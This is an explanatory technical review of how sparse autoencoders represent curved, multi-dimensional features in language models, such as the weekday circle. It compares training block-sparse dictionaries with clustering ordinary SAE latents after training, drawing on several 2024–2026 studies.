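# Finding curved features in neural networks: training dictionaries in blocks or grouping sparse autoencoder latents afterwards

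## Curved features, sparse autoencoders and the two routes

A sparse autoencoder is a model that researchers train on the internal states of a larger neural network to break those states into parts a person can read. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, each part is a single direction in space. This works well for a property that is more or less present, such as a text being in French. It works less well for the days of the week, because several language models arrange them in calendar order around a circle, which no single direction can describe. To find such shapes, researchers can either train an ordinary sparse autoencoder and then group its parts, or train a model whose parts have several dimensions from the start. Researchers disagree about which method finds real shapes more reliably and what the drawbacks are.

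### Activations, features and directions

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). This list, called the activation, is a vector x with d dimensions, where d ranges from several hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones. In a vision model, each layer computes an activation for each patch of an image. "Feature" usually means a property of the input that the activation encodes.

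Networks seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, which theorists call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys what theorists know about it. In the toy models used to develop the idea, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to one another, so if there are more than d features, some directions overlap, and measuring the activation along one of them also picks up part of the others. This works because only a few features are active on any one input.

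The linear representation hypothesis applies this picture to real networks. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) divide it into the claim that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line and the claim that an activation is a sparse sum of such features. They dispute only the first. Chris Olah made a similar division in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and a more intense feature is the same vector scaled up. Neither condition requires a feature to be one-dimensional. He thought most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of addition would send the field "back to the drawing board". Both routes to curved features still assume that features combine by addition.

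### The ordinary sparse autoencoder

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the architecture behind today's language models. An SAE has n latents, with n usually much larger than d. Its encoder turns an activation into a code z, a vector of n numbers most of which are zero:

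z = ReLU(E(x − c) + e)

E is an n × d matrix, c and e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = Dz + c = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₙDₙ + c

Column Dⱼ of the matrix D is the decoder direction of latent j, and zⱼ is how strongly that latent fires. Since zⱼ is never negative, a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but not subtract it.

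Training adjusts E, D, c and e so as to make this loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction loss. The other term adds up the firing strengths and multiplies the sum by a number λ, so codes with more activity score worse. As a side effect, this penalty shrinks the strength of every latent that fires, including those that should fire strongly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and fixed the number of active latents instead. Their encoder, z = TopK(E(x − c)), keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is just the reconstruction loss. Researchers can choose k directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. The Top-k version also reconstructed activations better at equal sparsity.

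Neither version of the objective specifies how latents should divide a concept among themselves. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by scattering decoder directions densely through the space, but it would be uninteresting. Two SAEs can therefore both reconstruct the same circle well while dividing it among their latents very differently.

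### The weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found the circle in GPT-2 small and in Mistral 7B. An idealised version of it takes two perpendicular unit vectors, u and v. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and let day a sit at the angle θ = 2πa/7. Its contribution to the activation is

m = r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

where r is the radius. The vector u is a direction. Read along u alone, Tuesday and Sunday give the same number, because cos(2π/7) equals cos(12π/7). Tilting u breaks that particular tie, but no tilt will lay the days along a line so that Sunday is next to Monday and every other neighbour is in place as well.

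The manifold is the closed curve that m traces as θ completes a full turn. More generally, a manifold here is a low-dimensional, usually curved shape traced by the activations of one concept as its value varies. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The circle's is one, because the angle is enough. Its spanning dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it, which is two for the circle. A helix also has intrinsic dimension one, but its spanning dimension is three. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) note in *Structuring Sparsity* that the gap can be much wider, since a curve may bend through many directions. For a decoder that adds up fixed directions, the relevant dimension is the spanning dimension.

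The shape in a real network is less clean. In GPT-2, the first principal component of the weekday activations, their strongest axis of variation, is intensity, which changes the radius of the circle. The circle appears when Engels and colleagues plot the second and third components, and they suggest that the whole shape is best thought of as a cone.

A circle counts as one two-dimensional feature, rather than two ordinary ones, because it isn't reducible. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and separate directions for each breed of dog would be parts that are never active together. The coordinates of a point on a circle are neither independent nor mutually exclusive, since knowing cos θ fixes sin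 θ up to its sign.

It is unclear whether models represent anything between the days. Olah suggested in 2024 that if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved towards the next day in Mistral 7B. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but found it small. Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway along the ring towards the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. They interpret these results as showing that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle.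 The circular arrangement held in their tests, so the weekdays still illustrate dimension, but they are a doubtful example of a continuous curve. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for later work.

### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise the linear representation hypothesis to curved features with what they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

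x = Σ mᵢ (summed over i in S), with each mᵢ on its own manifold Mᵢ

S, the set of features active for this token, is much smaller than the full set of features. A token in a sentence about a freezing Tuesday in 1987 might have one point from the weekday circle, one from a curve of temperatures and one from a curve of years, and nothing from the thousands of other manifolds. If every manifold is a ray, a straight half-line starting at zero, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition occurs when the dimensions of the subspaces spanned by each manifold add up to more than d.

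This is a hypothesis about activations. Bhalla and colleagues adopt it as a concrete case in which they can prove things, and they explicitly do not claim that networks satisfy it. Fel and colleagues treat it the same way. Much of the evidence on both routes comes from synthetic data built to this formula, so that evidence depends heavily on the hypothesis.

Curved features are hard to see because an activation adds several features together. An activation that contains a weekday and a temperature lies on the sum of their two manifolds, not on either one. An experimenter can bring out the weekday circle by writing sentences that differ only in the day. In ordinary text, other features vary at the same time, so some method has to separate them first.

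According to Fel and colleagues, taking an activation apart means finding which features are present and where the activation lies on each feature's manifold. Few features are active at once, so the choice of features is sparse, but there is no reason for the coordinates within a feature to be. Tuesday, for example, has a sizeable coordinate along both u and v, and a method that pushed one of them towards zero would distort the circle. Fel and colleagues conclude that sparsity should apply only to the choice of features. Both steps also depend on the subspaces in which the manifolds lie, which the method has to learn from the same activations. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) treats this as a separate inference problem.

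An ordinary SAE does not separate presence from position. Its sparsity penalty, or its limit of k active latents, applies to each latent individually, so a second coordinate for Tuesday uses as much of the budget as a new feature would.

### Two routes to the same manifolds

The dispute began in 2024, when Engels and colleagues successfully found their circles by clustering latents that an ordinary SAE had already learned. Soon afterwards Engels, with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann, tried to build an SAE that would learn the groups directly. His post *Negative Results on Group SAEs* reports that a few months of work produced little of use and left him sceptical of the whole direction. The idea returned in 2026, when a team at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the study of ordinary SAEs by Bhalla and colleagues and then the block-based method of Fel and colleagues. The two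 papers share many authors, so the people working on the two routes are not clearly separate teams.

Post hoc grouping means training an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE), then sorting its latents into clusters. Block-sparse training means learning a dictionary made of blocks, each a set of b directions that are active or inactive together.

| | Post hoc grouping | Block-sparse training |
|---|---|---|
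| Inputs | Activations, and an SAE, which may already exist | Activations, a number of blocks and a block size b |
| Training | Reconstruct x while few latents fire | Reconstruct x while few blocks fire; the b coordinates inside a firing block are free |
| After training | Score pairs of latents for relatedness, then sort the latents into clusters | No sorting |
| Output | Clusters of varying size, each a candidate feature | Blocks of at most b dimensions, each a candidate feature |
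| Evidence that a feature is present | At least one latent in the cluster fires | The block's coordinates, taken as a vector, are long enough for selection |
| Position on the feature | The part of x̂ that comes from the cluster | The part of x̂ that comes from the block |

Grouping latents after training requires a criterion for which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues clustered latents with similar decoder directions, while Bhalla and colleagues look at which latents tend to fire together or separately. Block-sparse training instead requires choosing the block size b, and b = 1 gives a dictionary of single directions. With either method, a researcher usually then plots the principal components of what one cluster or block contributes and looks for a shape.

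The disagreement is about how reliably each route recovers a feature, how much structure it assumes in advance, and what it costs.

The sharpest criticism of grouping's reliability comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who used it to recover known manifolds and one that nobody had described before. They call it "a workaround, not a solution" because many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the firing statistics used to group them. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, compared the two routes on synthetic manifolds. Blocks performed better, and their advantage grew when features tended to occur together. But training also split some manifolds between two blocks, a milder form of the fragmentation that blocks were meant to prevent. A block can have room for a whole manifold without ending up holding one, and *Guided Group Featurizers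 (GGF)* (2026) starts from this gap between capacity and learned organisation.

Grouping assumes, as the SAE does, that the basic unit is a single direction. It also assumes that latents related in direction or in firing belong to one manifold, but two concepts that often appear in the same sentences can meet that criterion without sharing any geometry. Engels pointed out in his post that a group of latents with similar meanings may be a multi-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional features that are merely correlated. Block-sparse training has the same problem, because a block of three dimensions can hold either three unrelated straight features or one curved one. It also assumes that each feature fits in a flat subspace of modest size, usually the same size for every feature.

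Grouping takes less work at first because it can start from existing SAEs. Engels and colleagues used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained for every layer of GPT-2, though they had to train their own for Mistral 7B. This advantage shrinks as dictionaries grow. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 activations has 16 million latents, so a method that compares every pair would need about 128 trillion comparisons. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) doubts that processing SAE directions after training is the most efficient pipeline, but it gives no measurements, and the company was by then developing its own architectures for the purpose. Block-sparse training requires a new dictionary for every layer of interest and may reduce reconstruction accuracy. When Dalili and Mahdavi compared their version with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 at a matched budget, it was better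 at predicting the members of concept families from a few coordinates but worse at reconstructing the activations.

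## What ordinary training does to a curved feature

An ordinary SAE can represent a circle exactly, and four latents are enough. Take the weekday circle with radius 1, so that a point on it is cos θ · u + sin θ · v, and suppose that no other feature is active. Let the four latents have encoder rows and decoder directions u, −u, v and −v, with all offsets at zero. After ReLU the code is

z = (max(cos θ, 0), max(−cos θ, 0), max(sin θ, 0), max(−sin θ, 0))

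and the decoder turns it back into cos θ · u + sin θ · v. On Tuesday, at θ = 2π/7, the u latent fires at 0.62 and the v latent at 0.78. On Thursday the −u latent fires at 0.90 and the v latent at 0.43. Each axis needs two latents because firing strengths can't be negative, but at most two of the four fire at once.

Now suppose only one latent may fire at a time. For a point at an angle φ from a latent's direction, the error is smallest when the latent fires with strength cos φ, which leaves an error of sin φ. With N evenly spaced directions, every point is within π/N of the nearest one, so the worst error is sin(π/N). Reducing that to 0.1, a tenth of the radius, takes 32 directions, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 315. With 32 directions, each latent detects points on an arc of about 11 degrees.

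### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. The first is capture, in which a small fixed set of latents spans the whole manifold and fires on all of it. Formally, an SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if there is a set S of latents, no larger than the manifold's spanning dimension, such that

‖m − Σ zⱼ(m)Dⱼ‖ ≤ ε (summed over j in S) for every point m on the manifold

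The same set of latents has to work at every point on the curve. Strictly, the set can have only as many latents as the feature's spanning dimension, which is two for a circle, so the four-latent solution doesn't qualify. But two non-negative latents can only reconstruct points in the wedge between their directions, so no ReLU code can meet the strict definition on a circle centred on zero. It is fairer to allow two latents per dimension, one for each sign, in which case the four latents do capture the circle.

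In the other two cases, the latents tile the manifold, each responding to one region of it. Under shattering, different latents cover separate parts of the manifold and rarely fire together. The 32 single directions are a pure case of shattering. Bhalla and colleagues compare such latents to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. The number of latents depends on the manifold's size, regardless of its spanning dimension.

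Under dilution, several latents fire at each point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold, so distant points share few latents. Many of the latents are partly redundant, and no small set captures the whole shape. The total number of latents is often at least ten times the spanning dimension. Bhalla and colleagues consider this the worst case for interpretation, because a shattered manifold at least follows a simple rule of one latent per region.

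An SAE can reconstruct a manifold well in all three cases, so the study distinguishes them by the number of latents involved and the signs of the couplings between those latents. The couplings come from an Ising model of which latents fire together. On synthetic mixtures of known shapes, raising the limit on active latents moved a Top-k SAE from shattering to capture and then to dilution.

### When a dictionary allows capture

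Bhalla and colleagues also prove a subspace recovery theorem, which gives conditions that guarantee capture. Write dᵢ for the spanning dimension of manifold i, to keep it apart from d, the dimension of the activation. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions. The conditions are:

- The dictionary contains dᵢ latents whose decoder directions span exactly the subspace that holds the manifold.
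- μ is less than 1/(2dᵢ − 1).
- The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most δ.

An idealised sparse code over that dictionary then captures the manifold with an error proportional to δ. The proof uses the fact that a point in the subspace has only one sparse description when decoder directions overlap little. Latents outside the chosen set can then have only a small total weight, at most a multiple of δ, so dropping them adds little error. The multiple grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2dᵢ − 1).

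For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, so every pair of decoder directions must be more than 70 degrees apart, counting opposite directions as the same line. The four-latent solution doesn't meet this condition, because it includes both u and −u. The idealised code needs only one of them, because its coefficients can be negative. It comes from orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks directions one at a time by how well each fits the part of the activation not yet explained. A trained encoder chooses all its latents in a single step and may choose worse ones.

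Real dictionaries don't meet the condition on μ. Dalili and Mahdavi took the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained on Mistral 7B and linked decoder directions with a cosine of at least 0.5. In the resulting clusters of more than three latents, the median was 1.67 latents per dimension needed to explain 80% of the cluster's variance. A single pair with a cosine of 0.5 breaks the condition for every manifold of two or more dimensions. The theorem therefore can't guarantee capture in such an SAE, though capture may still occur.

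The first condition matters more because it assumes that training has already produced latents that span the right plane. Dalili and Mahdavi ask whether training would produce such latents.

### Too few latents for the dimension

Their first result generalises the count of 32. Let k be the number of latents that may fire for one feature. (In a Top-k SAE, by contrast, the limit covers all the features on a token together.) At a fixed strength t, the points of the feature lie on a sphere of radius t inside its dᵢ-dimensional subspace. If k is smaller than dᵢ, reconstructing all of them to within ε takes a number of latents N that satisfies

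N ≥ C(t/ε)^((dᵢ − k)/k)

The constant C depends on dᵢ, on k and on how much of the sphere the feature occupies, but not on the error.

The bound comes from comparing areas. Any k latents span a flat subspace of at most k dimensions. The points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band whose area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(dᵢ − k). There are at most kNᵏ ways to choose the latents, and the bands together must cover everything the feature occupies. So Nᵏ(ε/t)^(dᵢ − k) can't fall below a positive constant, and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

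For a circle with k = 1, the exponent is 1, so a tenfold cut in the error multiplies the count by ten, as in the step from 32 to 315. The theorem lets a latent fire with either sign, which would halve both numbers but not change the exponent. For a six-dimensional feature, the same cut multiplies the bound by 100,000 if one latent may fire, by 100 if two may, and by 10 if three may. Once k reaches dᵢ, a smaller error no longer requires more latents, because dᵢ signed directions can rebuild the feature exactly.

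The bound assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere. The weekday circle does, since the sphere in two dimensions is a circle. A curve that winds through ten dimensions fills no such patch, so the number of single latents needed to cover it grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The rapid growth therefore applies to features that vary in many independent ways, and much less to a curve that spans many dimensions.

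Other active features also weaken the bound. To allow for them, Dalili and Mahdavi replace ε with ε + μst + η, where s is the number of active features, μ is now the largest overlap between two features' subspaces, and η is the noise. With ten active features and overlaps of 0.05, the effective error is at least half the radius, so the bound requires very few latents.

Their synthetic experiment shows the effect of a tight limit in a Top-k SAE. Each activation was the sum of four features drawn from a set of 256, whose dimensions ranged from 1 to 16. The SAE had 4,096 latents. For each feature, they counted the latents that supplied 90% of the contribution within that feature's subspace.

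| Latents allowed to fire | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

Most of these numbers are close to two latents per dimension, as the four-latent circle would suggest. A limit of 64 active latents averages 16 for each of the four features, which is enough for the largest. A limit of 32 averages only 8, and the SAE split the 16-dimensional features across hundreds of latents. It also reconstructed them badly, explaining 47% of the variance in their subspaces, compared with 93% at the limit of 64. In this experiment, Top-k training found compact sets of latents when the limit allowed enough active latents for each feature.

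### Why an ℓ1 penalty favours extra directions

The second result concerns SAEs with a sparsity penalty, and it applies even when any number of latents may fire. Dalili and Mahdavi consider one feature whose points are spread uniformly over the sphere of radius t. They give each point h the best possible code a, with coefficients of either sign, and average the loss

½‖h − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Suppose the dictionary holds only a basis of dᵢ perpendicular directions for the feature's subspace. Although these can reach every point in the subspace, adding one more direction inside it still lowers the average loss, provided λ is less than t/√dᵢ.

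Take dᵢ = 2, t = 1 and λ = 0.1, with u and v as the basis, and consider the point halfway between them, whose coordinates are both 0.707. The penalty shrinks each coefficient by λ, to 0.607, and leaves a residual of 0.1 along each axis. The loss is

½(0.1² + 0.1²) + 0.1(0.607 + 0.607) = 0.131

Now add the direction w = (u + v)/√2, which points straight at this point. Firing w costs 0.1 per unit of strength. The component of the residual along w is 0.1 × √2 = 0.141, so at first each unit of strength lowers the reconstruction term by 0.141, more than it costs. The proof keeps the other two coefficients where they were and fires w at 0.1 × (√2 − 1) = 0.041, which lowers the loss by 0.00086. If all three coefficients are free to change, the gain is much larger. The best code then uses w alone, at a strength of 0.9, and the loss is

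½(0.1²) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.095

The code with u and v is penalized for 1.21 units of strength, and the code with w is penalized for 0.9. The code with w does better only because it describes the same point with less total firing.

Over the whole circle, the average loss with u and v is 0.118. No dictionary can bring it below 0.095, the value when every point has a latent pointing straight at it. Extra directions can therefore remove at most about a fifth of the loss, and the first few remove most of that. If N evenly spaced, non-negative latents rebuild the circle exactly, their average total firing strength is tan(π/N)/(π/N), which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for sixteen.

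A dictionary of fixed width can't add a direction, so Dalili and Mahdavi also consider the case where the spare latents are copies of basis vectors. Rotating one copy towards the sum of the basis vectors by any angle, however small, lowers the loss, so a basis with spare copies is not even a local minimum.

Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that neither result proves that Top-k training must fragment a feature. The covering bound applies only when fewer latents fire for a feature than the feature has dimensions. The ℓ1 argument depends on a penalty on firing strength, which a Top-k SAE doesn't have. It also depends on ideal codes, which a trained encoder may be unable to produce.

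### Latents that rarer features could have used

Latents that tile one manifold are unavailable for anything else. How serious this is depends on how training divides a limited number of latents among features, which Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, reduce to an allocation problem. They assume that each latent serves a single feature, with a decoder direction inside that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces are perpendicular. The expected loss then splits into one term per feature:

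Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with the nᵢ adding up to n

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the remaining loss on it. An on/off feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features are like that, the optimum gives one latent to each of the n most common features. A manifold can be different because each additional latent tiling it may lower the loss a little more.

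Suppose that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on it falls as nᵢ^−β, where nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to n, the total number of latents. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)), so features found per latent fall towards zero as the SAE grows. This happens because adding another latent to a common manifold reduces the loss more than giving a rare feature its first latent. One manifold is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which only the most common feature was a manifold and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, the SAE found 3 million features.

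They then trained SAEs on single shapes to see how slowly the loss falls in practice. ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents, trained on a unit circle, divided it into ever narrower arcs, and the loss fell slightly with each increase in latents. The loss levelled off after dozens of latents for the circle, but took at least 10,000 for spheres in six to eight dimensions, where β was around 0.05. If α is larger than this β, real SAEs could be wasting most of their latents.

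The value of α is unknown. Michaud and colleagues take a range of 0.07 to 0.34 from scaling laws for language models, an approach they call highly speculative. They also estimate 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, but this estimate doesn't seem to follow from the data. In their model the slope is −(1 + α), so the measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 would make α negative.

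In a more reassuring experiment, the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, and the loss levelled off at about 2dᵢ latents, or four for a circle. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs (in the latter, each latent is zero below a learned threshold). Michaud and colleagues think these SAEs had learned a basis with one latent for each sign of each basis vector, which for a circle gives u, −u, v and −v. Varying the radius is also more realistic, since Engels and colleagues found that the weekday activations in GPT-2 vary in intensity.

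This seems to contradict the ℓ1 result, which holds at every radius above λ√dᵢ and therefore for a mixture of such radii. The encoder probably explains the difference. On a circle of fixed radius, a latent with a negative offset fires only on the arc nearest its direction. When the radius varies, the same latent fires on a wide arc at a large radius and on a narrow arc, or not at all, at a small one. Ideal codes don't have this problem, so the ℓ1 loss may favour tiling that a one-step encoder can't produce.

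Evidence that real SAEs tile manifolds heavily is mixed. An SAE that tiles a low-dimensional manifold heavily should have many decoder directions almost parallel to a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and a larger share in an SAE for the vision model Inception v1. The Inception pairs may just be duplicate latents, which an ℓ1 penalty does little to discourage. They leave open whether SAEs in practice use so many latents on manifolds that they miss rare features.

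### What SAEs do on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues measured the outcome in a working language model. They trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where activations have 4,096 dimensions, using 500 million tokens of text. There were five types:

- SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty
- JumpReLU SAEs
- Top-k SAEs
- BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the limit on active latents to a whole batch, so the number can differ between tokens
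- Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activation

The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and all but the ℓ1 type were trained for 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. For the main analysis, the researchers kept the 16 of 25 SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

To obtain known manifolds, the researchers wrote sentences that varied in one respect, such as the temperature, a person's age, a colour code or the year, and recorded the activation at the last token. They then tested whether the latents captured each manifold, using a greedy procedure that picks the decoder direction explaining the most variance in the manifold's activations, removes the part it explains, and repeats this on what is left. After each step, they reconstructed the manifold from only the latents selected so far, using those latents'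 actual activation strengths.

If an SAE had captured a circle, this curve would level off after about four latents. Instead, the variance explained kept rising and leveled off well beyond the spanning dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. However, the curve is an average over manifolds and SAE types, so it could hide individual cases of capture. The latents are also selected only by direction, so the set can include some that fit the manifold well but seldom fire on it, which would make it look larger than necessary.

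Plots of individual latents support the conclusion more directly. The researchers took 199 sentences that differed only in the year and plotted how strongly each SAE's top ten latents fired for each one. Neuroscientists call such plots tuning curves. Each latent responded smoothly over a limited range of years, and the ranges overlapped. Most SAEs also had latents for the decade and latents for the last digit of the year, which fired once every ten years. In such an SAE, 1987 would activate one latent for the 1980s and another for years ending in 7.

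This code is compact, because ten digit latents and about twenty decade latents could label all 199 years. It also means a latent's region needn't be one connected stretch of the manifold, since a latent for years ending in 7 covers about twenty separate places on the curve. Llama may well represent the digit and the decade as features in their own right. If so, these latents reflect Llama's features as well as the SAE's way of dividing a curve.

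Temperature looks more like ordinary tiling. Goodfire describes one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat that fires at the other. On the weekday circle, Bhalla and colleagues found latents that each respond selectively to one day. Gupta and colleagues concluded that Llama has seven discrete weekday states. If they are right, one latent per day reasonably describes what the model represents, although it leaves out the order of the days.

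An ordinary SAE preserves the geometry of a curved feature but spreads it over many latents, and does not show which of them belong together. When Bhalla and colleagues reconstructed a manifold from more and more latents, each one added a local patch, and together the patches came to cover the whole geometry. They also compared different SAEs. The decoder directions matched poorly, and so did the codes on random text, but the codes for points on a given manifold matched closely.

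## Grouping latents after training

To put a curved feature back together from an ordinary SAE, a researcher has to work out which latents share it. Methods that do this after training follow roughly the same steps:

1. Run a large sample of text through the network and the SAE, and record the code z for each token.
2. Compute an affinity for every pair of latents, meaning a number for how closely related they are.
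3. Sort the latents into clusters with high affinities inside each cluster and low ones between clusters.
4. Rebuild the activations from one cluster alone, by setting every other latent to zero before decoding.
5. Plot the principal components of these partial reconstructions and look for a shape.

For a cluster C, the fourth step computes

x̂(C) = Σ zⱼDⱼ (summed over j in C)

on every token where at least one latent in C fires.

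Older algorithms for finding subspaces cluster the data points. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this assumes each point belongs to one subspace. An activation usually belongs to several manifolds at once, so it doesn't fit in a single cluster. A latent can be assigned to a single cluster if it helps represent only one manifold.

The methods differ mainly in their affinity. Some compare where latents point, and others compare when they fire.

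### Latents that point in similar directions

Engels and colleagues measure the similarity of two latents by the cosine between their decoder directions, which requires no text. They expect the sparsity penalty to discourage rebuilding a circle from two latents that must fire together, so training is likely to spread many latents around the plane, each pointing in nearly the same direction as its neighbours. The simplest version of the method links every pair of latents whose cosine exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. Latents on opposite sides of the circle have a cosine of −1, but they end up in the same cluster because a chain of neighbours connects them.

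This argument works only if the SAE tiles the circle finely. When N latents are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of cos(2π/N), which is 0.98 for 32 latents, 0.62 for seven and 0 for four. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would find the set of seven and miss the set of four, although four latents are enough to rebuild the circle exactly. Bhalla and colleagues argue more generally that latents that capture a manifold may be almost perpendicular to one another. They add that even when latents tile a manifold, those covering adjacent regions need not have similar directions.

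Engels and colleagues clustered the roughly 25,000 latents of an existing SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They used spectral clustering, which finds groups from the leading eigenvectors of the affinity matrix, and set the number of clusters to 1,000. They looked at plots for about 500 clusters. In three of those clusters, the points lay in order around a circle, one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the 20th century.

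Their SAEs for Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents, too many to run spectral clustering easily. Instead, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, removed links below 0.5 and treated each connected set as a cluster. At layer 8 this gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found the circles of days and months again, but nothing else that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. The circle of days also included "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and the circle of months included the seasons, with "winter" between December and January.

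The result depends on the cosine threshold. When the researchers varied it, a low threshold merged all the latents into one cluster and a high one left every latent by itself. The weekday cluster appeared over a fairly stable range between these extremes, and the number of neighbours made little difference. However, the researchers could recognise that range only because they already knew which cluster to look for, so someone searching for an unknown feature could not choose the threshold this way.

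About 2,500 plots yielded only five circles. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether they had failed to interpret some clusters, whether most features have more than two dimensions, whether the clustering was too weak, or whether there are few such features to find. Evidence from a vision model suggests that weak clustering may be part of the reason. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) includes a cosine-based map of the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE for one layer of InceptionV1. The map arranged latents within a family, such as the curve detectors, in a meaningful order, but the boundaries between families, which a clustering algorithm needs, were unclear.

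Engels and colleagues expected a large improvement from adding information about when latents fire. They suggested using the larger of two latents' cosine similarity and Jaccard similarity. The Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one fires.

### Latents that fire together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used Jaccard similarity alone in a 2024 project that also appeared as *Compositionality and Ambiguity*. For each pair of latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, they divided the number of tokens on which both fired by the number on which either fired. The division keeps latents that fire on many tokens from looking related to everything. In GPT-2 they also ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise. The resulting graph of latents still had very many weak links, so they searched for the cut-off at which the largest connected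 cluster had at most 200 latents. This left most latents isolated.

One of the remaining clusters, in Gemma, covers statements of quantity. A central latent fires on every such statement, and others fire on particular phrases such as "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" latents fire together, they describe a position on a scale, with the text ranging from "many of" to "almost all of" as the "all of" latent becomes relatively stronger. Other clusters seem to have formed for different reasons. One in GPT-2 combines latents for individual weekdays with a latent for whether the token contains a space. In another, latents for different meanings of "how" fire together when the meaning is ambiguous.

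Clarke and colleagues repeated the analysis on SAEs of seven widths, from 768 to 49,152 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. In wider SAEs, latents co-occurred less often and the clusters were smaller. They find this reassuring because it suggests that people can interpret more latents individually as SAEs grow. Shattering could also explain the result, which would be less reassuring. If a wider SAE divides a curve into narrower pieces, the latents for those pieces stop firing together even though they still describe one feature. Clarke and colleagues also found that many latents co-occur much less often than chance would predict. Shattered manifolds would produce such pairs, but so would latents for subjects that never appear in the same text.

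Clusters can also cover much more than a single concept. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, took an SAE with about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ran 50,000 documents through it. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens. From these counts they computed five affinities, including Jaccard similarity and the phi coefficient (the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables). Spectral clustering into two groups separated latents for code and mathematics from those for English text. With three groups, the English latents divided mainly into those for short messages and dialogue and those for long scientific papers.

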